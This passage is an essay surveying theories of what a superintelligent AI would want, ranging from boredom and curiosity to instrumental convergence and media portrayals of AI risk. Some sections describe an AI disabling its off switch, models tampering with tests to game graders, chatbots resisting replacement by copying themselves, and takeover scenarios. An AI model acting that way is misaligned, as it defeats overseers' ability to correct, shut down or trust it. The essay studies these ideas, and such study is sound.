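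Giving the agent a more interesting option doesn't help. Suppose it can also write poems. The bonus for an untried option is infinite, so the agent writes a poem, counts the cubes this produced, and records zero. It writes a second poem a few dozen tries later, and a third only after more than 4,000 tries in total.

The critics are right that a superintelligence would need something like boredom, but it would get bored of methods and keep the goal. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* draws the same distinction. Evolution may have given us a taste for novelty to make us explore, but what he calls "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty" has become one of our final goals. A machine that wanted only paperclips would spend some of its resources looking for more efficient ways to make them, and most of the rest making them.

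People also disagree about whether a paperclip-making AI's work would be interesting. Some think that turning a whole universe into paperclips would raise an endless supply of hard problems. Others think that variety disappears as an agent approaches perfection. In chess endgames that computers have solved completely, for example, the best moves often follow no strategy a human can recognise. The answer would matter to a spectator, but the machine would keep making paperclips either way.

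For boredom to make the agent drop its goal, the payoff in the formula would have to measure something other than cubes. If the agent scored each activity by how much it learned, making cubes would score well at first and badly once there was nothing left to learn about it. Or the agent might have several goals and value each additional cube less than the last, so that another activity eventually became more attractive. Venkatesh Rao, in *Intelligence Reconsidered*, points out that people usually imagine a superintelligence using its intelligence as a means to some end, and do not ask whether an AI might think because it enjoys thinking. A machine like that could get bored of cubes. But the original machine was dangerous because cubes were assumed to be its only final goal, and that would not be true of this one.

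### Sophistication

People who hold the second model think a superintelligence would be too sophisticated to want to make cubes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, opposes the belief that a paperclip-making AI would reflect on its goals and "reject them as being stupid". In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that bakes 300-metre-tall cheesecakes and a human who asks why it can't "reason its way out of this obviously silly preference". A related view is that more intelligent minds are drawn to richer or more meaningful values.

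The argument seems to be that intelligent agents avoid doing stupid things, and filling the world with cubes is stupid, so an intelligent agent would not do it.

The word "stupid" changes meaning between the first sentence and the second. Driving to a shop you know is closed is stupid because it won't get you what you want, and intelligence does protect an agent from mistakes like that. But when someone calls collecting bottle caps stupid, they usually mean that they see no value in bottle caps. A collector who finds rare ones cheaply is not making a mistake about how to get them. If "stupid" means "a poor means to the agent's ends", the second sentence is false of a machine that wants cubes. If it means "worthless to us", the first sentence no longer follows from what intelligence is.

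Arbital offers a test to distinguish the two meanings. Suppose aliens credibly promised to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, and we would remember to eat, do research and plan ahead. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking without being paid.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two faults that a human might find in an AI. One AI keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. It has a reason to correct itself, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Another AI keeps baking giant cheesecakes, and it has no more reason to change than a paperclip maximiser does. They suggest it might ask the human why people are "trapped" in loving their families.

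A third use of "stupid" gives the sophistication model its best case. Someone who plays a phone game until three in the morning may call this stupid because they also want to sleep, keep their job and see their friends. They are judging one of their wants by the others. People often do this, and sometimes they give up the want.

The argument that agents protect their current goals does not cover minds with mixed motives very well, because such a mind can have good reasons, by its own standards, to get rid of some of those motives. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, but all his relevant motives favor refusing. A smoker who craves cigarettes and also wants to live to see his grandchildren might gladly take a pill that removed the craving.

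Human goals are also less orderly than the division into final and instrumental goals implies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this, though they don't expect reflection to make AIs safe. Somebody who drives to the same supermarket a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away, so what was only a means has partly become an end. Some people who were indifferent to slavery because the enslaved were not their own tribe later came to care, apparently changing whom they cared about and not just their strategy. Others have had their principles permanently changed by a novel or a film.

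If AIs turned out to have similarly mixed motives, they might revise their goals too. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that thought and new information can change what people find rewarding, sometimes enough to override biological drives. If intelligence in general has this effect, we "cannot expect consistent pursuit of the originally programmed goal". *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* applies a similar idea to a future agent built on a language model. An agent that thinks at length about complicated tasks may also think about why it is doing them, and could discover that it was wrong about what its main goal was.

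The possibility of such revisions weakens the picture of a machine that wants only one thing forever. But the revised goals would still depend on the ones the machine started with, so they might not be good for us. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably become more dangerous. Wise people torn between spite and harmony may tend to choose harmony, but an AI could be torn between much stranger drives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs lack all human motivational machinery by default. That may be too strong for language models, which learn from so much human writing, though nobody knows how far learning to write like a person gives a system a person's motives.

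Reflection could even make things worse. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only some goals would remain stable when a powerful AI reflected on them, and that goals friendly to humans might not be among them. A machine that stopped making cubes because they took time away from solving puzzles would have outgrown a petty goal, but it might still want the same titanium and the same planet for its puzzles.

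### Curiosity

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a loftier goal that he thinks would leave room for people. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes him as saying that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

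The blog Astral Codex Ten replied within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that scientists are curious about fruit flies and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious machine might find human suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation. Even if human flourishing interested it, it would eventually learn a lot about it and want to study something else.

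In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that Mars is "kind of boring" because it is a bunch of rocks, and that a machine trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the machine could turn them into. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and the machine would lose everything it could have learned from watching humans.

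This argument is much better than the comparison with rocks because it weighs what the machine would gain against what it would lose. But it supports keeping some humans in whatever conditions are most informative, not necessarily keeping all eight billion alive and free. Musk also mentioned that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are still endangered, and the people who protect them usually care about them as well as finding them interesting. Musk offers only probabilities, and doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

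Giving a machine the right kind of curiosity would also be hard. In an Astral Codex Ten scenario, developers reward an AI for acting curious until it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which is easiest to achieve if the solar system is empty. Or it might seek complexity in a mathematical sense, by which random noise is more complex than people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might remove its own curiosity once it could calculate directly which information was worth having.

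### Indifference

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked for decades on artificial curiosity, which he describes in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* as motivating agents to invent experiments from which they learn something new about the world. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says superintelligent machines will be "super interested in us" until they understand life and civilisation, and then mostly interested in each other, as frogs are in other frogs. On this account, the boredom that people hoped would save them from the cubes would also end the machine's interest in people.

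Schmidhuber does not find this alarming. He told BCG that we are smarter than ants, but "you are not going to kill them". He also expects the machines to leave Earth because space has far more energy, and Axios (2017) quotes him predicting that they will "march out to where the resources are".

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, had a different reason for thinking that machines would leave us alone. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his last book published in Nautilus, argues that intelligent machines will need organic life to keep the planet cool, "initially at least". Lovelock expects them to see us roughly as we see plants, and suggests that their scientists may exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. This need protects us only while it lasts, and Euronews (2019) describes a later stage in which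 the machines have no use for oxygen or water and might make the Earth lethal to us. According to a reply in UnHerd, even the first stage might not be safe, because machines that powerful could cool the planet by getting rid of its atmosphere.

The comparison with ants is less comforting than Schmidhuber suggests. Most people have nothing against ants, but builders still pour concrete over their nests. A nest's survival depends on whether someone wants the land, because the ants' interests don't affect the decision. Schmidhuber comes close to this point himself. He told The Hindu that we should fear those who share our goals and have to fight us for them, and he conceded that humans have exterminated many species by accident. A machine that wants energy and raw materials shares a goal with us in this sense, even if it never thinks about us.

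The abundance of resources in space would not guarantee that an indifferent machine spared us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that such a machine could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, and would have reason to use the living world if it contained more energy than extraction would take. The machine could also kill us by building collectors around the Sun and leaving the Earth to freeze. The horse population fell dramatically when cars replaced horses, and many of the remaining horses are there because people like them, a reason an indifferent machine would not have for keeping us.

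A superintelligence that ignores us is safe only if it doesn't need what we need and doesn't destroy those things while getting something else. That might be the case if it wanted very little or left before building much here. But it would start out on Earth, and the nearest materials for its first factories and rockets would be ours.

Christiano replies to Soares that an AI would give up extraordinarily little by sparing us. He guesses that killing humans would give it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. A similar argument applies to sunlight. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, a report of a speech by Schmidhuber, the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine could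 collect almost all the rest and still let ours through.

A completely indifferent machine would have no reason to leave that gap. But Christiano doubts that complete indifference is likely, because preferences form messily and there are many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Soares answers that his argument was only about machines that don't care at all. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to replace us with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing us.

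Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he considers indifference one of the less likely causes. He is more worried about a war between AIs. A machine with no competitors would gain little by moving a couple of days faster, but if it had a rival, those days could decide which of them gets most of the resources. It might then not slow down for people it would otherwise have spared.

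## Survival, domination, or no wants at all

The machines in famous films are rarely indifferent to us. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew to save itself. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) describes how HAL begs and bargains with the astronaut disconnecting it, while its voice slows and turns childlike. In *The Terminator*, a defence computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

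Some people expect a superintelligence to fight for its life or for power. Others find this silly because they think a machine cannot want anything. Both groups tend to assume that a machine would fight us only if it had something like a human desire. That assumption is probably wrong, and much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on it.

### The urge to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) gives a plausible account of where the fear of AI domination comes from. Pinker writes that stories of AI takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He traces some humans' wish to rule to testosterone-sensitive circuits shaped by natural selection. He finds it telling that few forecasters imagine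 AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compares the fear of an AI takeover to a fear that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He thinks a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

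The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, and mostly live alone. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve even a survival instinct.

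These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone would make a machine power-hungry, but they don't show that it would be safe. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence also implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to serve. The premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue that a superintelligence might be dangerous.

The contrast with evolution may also be less sharp than it looks. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about this argument, describes optimists as believing that evolved aliens might threaten us but machines we build would not. Yet language models learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, and companies copy the models that do well and drop the rest. A system could spread just because it was good at getting people to copy it.

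### From a goal to a conflict

Instrumental convergence needs no urge to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The robot compares plans by a single standard, the chance that the coffee arrives.
2. Like the paperclip machine, it would fail if someone switched it off, so staying on is an instrumental goal.
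3. Anyone who might press the switch lowers the chance of coffee, so the robot has a reason to stop them.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will switch the robot off. If it goes straight for the coffee, it succeeds 98% of the time. If it disables the switch first, it has a 0.5% risk of damaging itself and never fetching the coffee, so it succeeds 99.5% of the time. It therefore disables the switch, without any fear or ambition, because doing so makes it more likely to fetch the coffee. If the risk of damage were 5%, it would leave the switch alone.

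Stephen Omohundro, who published two early papers on the idea in 2008, called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out a tax return, but few would say they have a drive to do it.

The machine also protects something different from what an animal protects. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with its goal exists later. Bostrom therefore considers protecting the goal from change more fundamental than staying alive. Unlike an animal, such a program might accept its own end if a duplicate was ready to take over.

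Conflict with people becomes more likely as the machine's plans grow. More matter and energy could give it faster computers, backups and defences, which Bostrom thinks would be worth having even for a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet. Once it could build a self-copying space probe, it could colonise much of the universe by launching just one.

A modest goal might not prevent this. A machine that wanted to make just 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then use more resources to check the count. Each check would add almost nothing to its confidence, but if using resources had no downside and it had no better use for them, it would keep checking. People could interfere with its work, and their bodies and planet are made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with them until it expected to do better without them.

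### Fetching coffee like a person

Geoffrey Hinton gave a short version of the argument to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* in 2026. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". In a 2025 lecture he had been less careful and stated the folk theory, saying of chatbots that "they want to survive like we do". His argument doesn't require AI to want survival in the way humans do.

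The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that humans do not operate like this. If she asks you to get her a cup of coffee, you don't start gathering all the resources in the world and making sure nobody can stop you. She thinks the argument makes a false assumption about how intelligence works.

Hinton assumes an agent that looks for anything that would make it more likely to achieve its goal, and that has little to lose by acting on what it finds. Mitchell assumes that a goal comes with limits that nobody has to state. Someone fetching coffee also wants to stay out of prison, keep their friends and get home by six, and they are satisfied with a good enough chance of getting the coffee. They would lose far more by seizing the café than the coffee is worth. But people take easy precautions, such as checking that they have their wallet, and people with larger and longer-lasting aims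 often gather money and power.

Mitchell's example shows that Hinton's "any" is too strong, but it is consistent with a weaker claim, that agents take such precautions when the benefit to their goals outweighs the drawbacks. Bostrom allows that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it had no easy way to do so, or if rivals had already taken them. A superintelligence would resemble the person more than Russell's robot if it cared about many other things that a takeover would damage. However, greater ability makes precautions easier to take, and so more likely to be worthwhile.

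LeCun told Russell that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people could correct the goal when problems appeared. Russell replied that Facebook had already given a powerful system the wrong objective when it maximised clicks. LeCun thought this example helped his case, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook's system could not resist the change, whereas a machine that understood the correction and wanted to keep its goal would have a reason to prevent it.

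Pinker likewise trusts the common sense that goes into designing food processors and table saws, partly because he expected progress in AI to be slow. That expectation has not held up well. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. But Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that executives at some AI companies now explicitly plan to build superintelligence.

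Pinker also argues that the paperclip story refutes itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to rearrange matter but unable to understand a simple request. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not features that engineers might forget to add. He is probably right that a superintelligence would understand the request, but it would not have to care what the speaker meant, and it could balance only the goals it had.

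### Corporations

Mitchell's explanation for why the paperclip argument seems obvious to so many people comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the imagined machine is a description of a corporation. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet never step back, as most adults have done, and ask whether its current course is a good idea. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them may be capable of such reflection, but the market does not reward them for it.

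Chiang accepts that the fear is probably sincere. He thinks technologists assume an AI would stop at nothing because that is how they behave, and that they have created "a devil in their own image". In a 2023 New Yorker essay, the source of the title *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), he argues that the real danger is AI that strengthens corporations as they harm workers and the environment.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that corporations and the imagined AIs both relentlessly pursue one goal and ignore most of what humans value. But he argues that this likeness isn't evidence that the fear is mistaken, just as the likeness between fusion power plants and stars isn't evidence that fusion power is impossible. He also disputes that the theory began in the tech industry. He traces it to Bostrom in Oxford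 and to Yudkowsky, and says the industry took it up later.

Chiang may be right about why the idea appeals to some people, though he offers no evidence that people who work in cut-throat companies find it more convincing than others do. The comparison can also support the people he criticises. A corporation has no feelings, and everyone who works for it may be decent, but it can still pollute a river and lobby against the law that would stop it. Alexander's example is Facebook. Its employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Corporations are limited by staff who can refuse or resign and by courts that can fine them, while a superintelligence might not face those limits.

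### Machines without wants

Many AI researchers hold the tool view, on which machines have no goals of their own that could conflict with ours. Mitchell thinks people imagine a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Nobody worries that Sora, a system that makes videos, will secure its power supply before making a clip. Language probably does mislead people in this way, but Sora also differs from the systems that worry Hinton in that it makes a video on request and doesn't carry out long plans in the world.

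The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gives a deeper reason to think that today's machines want nothing. He works on the enactive approach, which traces thinking back to how living things keep themselves alive. Its founding idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined "autopoiesis" to describe systems that continually produce themselves. In a cell, for example, chemical processes make the membrane and other parts that those processes need to continue.

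Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a cell has two conflicting needs: it must open itself to its surroundings to take in matter and energy, and close itself off to remain a distinct thing. It survives by constantly adjusting its exchanges with the world. Because it could fail to do this and die, some things are good for it and others bad, and on this account caring begins with that risk.

A language model has nothing comparable to lose, since a chatbot doesn't start to fall apart when it produces the wrong words. Di Paolo says that an AI that cared about its survival would need a body, though not necessarily a human-shaped one. Its parts would have to depend on each other and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would hold together. He imagines a robot that loses its skills when it doesn't practise them and may overheat when it does. Such a robot might ask whether a task could wait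 until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars. Quanta Magazine concludes that Hinton's argument fails because self-preservation would have to be the core goal, not a subgoal.

But living things do not always put survival first. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and people sometimes give their lives for a cause. Even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires, a machine may be able to act to protect something without caring about it.

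One way to test this is to see how a system responds to an obstacle. A jammed vending machine doesn't try another way to deliver the chocolate, but the chess program Stockfish finds a different way to win when an opponent blocks its attack. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win in this sense, without implying that it feels anything. The description is useful because it helps people predict Stockfish's moves. For example, they can expect it to defend its queen even if it has no feelings.

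The chess engine Stockfish never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it considers only chess positions. To act as if it wanted to survive, a system would need a model of the world that included its own off switch, a way to affect the switch, and a goal that shutdown would frustrate. An agent that ran a company's servers for months could have all of these without a body or any feelings. Mitchell concedes something close to this when she warns that AI systems with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

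A defender of the enactive approach could still say that such a system has only borrowed goals, and that it would fail where a living thing would revise its aims. The second claim is a prediction about the abilities of machines without bodies, and it may be false. The tool view is easiest to defend for systems with few options, and becomes harder to defend as developers build agents that make and revise plans.

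### Motives from training

If a machine's motives do not come from intelligence or from evolution, they have to come from how people build it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that "is being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want", because training keeps whatever reliably leads to success, including the pursuit of a goal despite obstacles. That goal may not be the one the developers intended. In the same way, evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, but it also left us craving ice cream. Kraus doubts how much this comparison proves. No engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the system and change it, and they have to sell useful products that comply with the law.

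Paul Christiano has warned of one way this supervision could fail. In November 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the worry is that training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

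Suppose a model writes computer programs and a grader runs tests on them. Honest work passes on 70 tasks out of 100. Tampering with the tests passes on 80, because the grader notices it on only 20. Training therefore strengthens tampering, although nobody asked for it. If a better grader noticed tampering on 40 tasks, honest work would score higher, until the model found a subtler trick that the grader noticed on only 10.

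Students who learn to pass the exam without learning the subject are a familiar example of this, but they usually want other things too, and the exam ends. A very capable system that wanted high scores above all would have a reason to take control of the grading and stop people from correcting its scores. It is uncertain whether training produces such a general desire. A model might learn only to tamper with tests when it writes programs, which would be a nuisance but not an attempt to take power. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that fixing these failures and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach gives us better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

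Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless, at least without a breakthrough in alignment. He begins by asking how a machine could find the actions needed to found a company or invent a new science, since random actions would never achieve either. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The machine might imitate people who already know what to do, or it might have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, as systems do when they learn by trial and error from rewards.

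Byrnes thinks that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because the humans they imitate mostly aren't. Search, by contrast, finds whatever maximises the objective, including methods the programmers would hate. Even an objective like making a person happy can lead to drugging them by force, and a penalty for lying can teach a system to avoid getting caught.

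The argument then depends on whether imitation could produce a superintelligence, and Byrnes says it could not. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented science, industry and the rest of the modern economy with nobody to copy. He thinks the models would fail to do the same unless something in the box selected the new ideas that worked, and that this selection would gradually dilute whatever they had learned from us.

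A commenter on the essay replied that a good enough imitation of humans would include how they invent things and the social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. Developers also increasingly train language models by trial and error, so a system might gain the power of search while keeping human-like goals. Byrnes answers that models can imitate a person who has learned a subject but not the process by which people learn something entirely new. This seems the most doubtful step in his argument, because it relies on a prediction about what a whole family of systems will never do. His own explanation of human kindness also shows that ruthlessness is avoidable, since he thinks our brains run on search and reward too and that evolution made us less ruthless by giving us social instincts.

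At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers build an instinct of this kind into AI, something like a maternal instinct, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thought most such machines would not want to remove the instinct, since they would not want us to die. This fits Bostrom's point that agents protect their goals, a tendency that would work in our favour here.

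Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. A developer who rewarded an AI for maternal behaviour would face Christiano's problem again, because the AI might learn to look caring to the grader. Human mothers also overrule their babies constantly and expect them to grow up. Still, the proposal avoids the mistake of assuming that intelligence brings kindness, since it requires designers to build kindness in.

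### How AI systems behave now

Current systems give some evidence about these folk theories, though none is superintelligent. Little of their behaviour looks like a wish to rule. They do exploit flaws in their scoring, as earlier game-playing programs did, and this favours the view that motives come from training.

Tests in which a chatbot resists replacement are harder to interpret, because different motives could produce the same behaviour. The resistance would stop at different times depending on the motive.

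| Why a system might resist replacement | When it should stop resisting |
|---|---|
| It wants to live | Only when it has no way left to resist |
| Surviving serves its goal | When its replacement would pursue the goal equally well |
| It imitates characters who resist | When the situation no longer resembles such a story |
| Resisting scored well in training | When further training stops rewarding it |

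In the test that Quanta Magazine describes, researchers gave the chatbot a goal, told it that nothing else mattered, and then let it learn that the company no longer wanted to advance that goal and was therefore replacing it. The test is weak evidence for a wish to live. Quanta takes the instructions to mean that there is little to worry about, but Hinton's argument is about what a machine will do with goals that people give it. The test's more serious flaw is that the researchers also described how the chatbot could copy itself, so it did not have to work out that step.

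The strict tool view is hard to apply to agents that already carry out multi-step plans, whether or not they feel anything. A superintelligence might still behave very differently from these agents if, as Byrnes expects, developers build it by another method.

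## How stories and the press spread these ideas

Most people get their ideas about what machines want from films, newspapers, social media and colleagues, often after several retellings, rather than from reading transcripts of chatbot tests. Researchers have studied all of these channels, but they have mostly analysed what people write and much less often asked audiences how they interpret it.

### Hopes and fears in fiction

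*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their visions of AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then have no use for each other. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn on them. Cave and Dihal think that whether people feel hope or fear depends on control, so an army of robots is a hope for its owner as long as it obeys.

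These categories describe what might happen to people, not what a machine would want. Only the last fear requires a machine that acts against its makers, and stories give such machines very different motives. HAL wants to save itself, while another machine might want to rule. Someone counting stories about uprisings would put both in the same category.

Cave and Dihal then joined Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out how many people in Britain knew these stories. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their survey of 1,078 members of an online panel, with answers weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight statements in random order, without the labels in the table below. They said which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.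 Respondents used a similar scale to rate how likely each statement was to come true.

| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence (fear) | Make us over-reliant and replace us in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising (fear) | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
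| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation (fear) | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality (hope) | Improve medicine until we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

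Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend was meant as a hope, but it worried almost three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that many respondents saw the fear behind the hope and reacted to both.

The best-known statements did not cause the most concern, which they would have done if repetition alone made stories frightening. Across the eight statements, the correlation between how many people had heard a statement and how many were concerned about it is close to zero. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence, though far fewer had heard of it. People did rate the more familiar statements as more likely, with a correlation of about 0.8. They may come to believe what they often hear, or journalists may write more about things that are plausible anyway. The familiar statements also mostly described modest changes,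 such as smarter weapons, which are easier to believe in than eternal life. Both correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only eight statements.

The 45% of respondents who marked the uprising statement as concerning did not necessarily all expect a hostile machine. The statement was that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and it did not mention a motive. Respondents might have imagined a machine that hates people, one that ignores them, or a government that owns all the powerful computers.

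The survey also gives little direct evidence that films gave people the idea. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. People with less education and income knew the uprising narrative less well than others did (39% against 47%), which surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator. People may absorb a film's ideas without thinking to mention the film, and some focus-group members in later research did mention films.

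The researchers admit that they worded the statements on obsolescence and alienation too similarly, since both covered relationships. The answers also come from one country and predate ChatGPT by several years.

### Newspapers and social media

Newer studies use much larger collections of text and analyse most of it by computer. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported effects of AI and summarise every negative effect, which left 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

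About half of the 16,312 articles (50.6%) mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal harms, such as breaches of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, or nearly 1,200 articles, which is under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected. The share of articles mentioning existential risks was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and lowest in Africa.

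The existential risk category covers human extinction, loss of control that leads to war, and machines that act against human interests. It doesn't separate machines that seek power from machines that follow a badly chosen goal, so it can't show which folk theory an article conveyed. The researchers also dropped half of their twelve categories because GPT-4o, which did the coding, missed too many cases in them. In their check, it put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three quarters of the articles they had found, so the results describe free news better than news in general.

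The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. In a story about a criminal who uses AI to clone a voice, the criminal has the motive and the AI is a tool. Readers of ordinary AI news may therefore see AI described as a tool without desires much more often than as a machine that wants to rule, although neither study measured this.

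How often an idea appears in print does not show how many readers believe it, and finding that out requires asking them. An article can mention extinction only to ridicule the idea. Readers skip most of what newspapers publish and disagree with some of the rest, and editors may be responding to their readers' worries instead of creating them.

The words writers use may still matter, because they make some thoughts easier to have than others. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software turned each word into a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. It then grouped words with similar lists into clusters, and the researchers named each cluster.

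In the Twitter cluster labelled "Existential Risk", the words nearest the centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Three of these are verbs that suit a conqueror. The newspaper cluster labelled "Dystopia" consisted almost entirely of terms for science fiction, so journalists seem to discuss bad futures with AI largely in the vocabulary of novels and films. But the method doesn't separate warnings from denials, because "AI will never take over" brings the same words together as "AI will take over".

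*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how news outlets, the research press, TikTok and Reddit describe language models in health care. Overall, humanlike descriptions became slightly less common over time, though the research press differed a great deal from the other channels. Very few items on any platform explained that the models generate their text.

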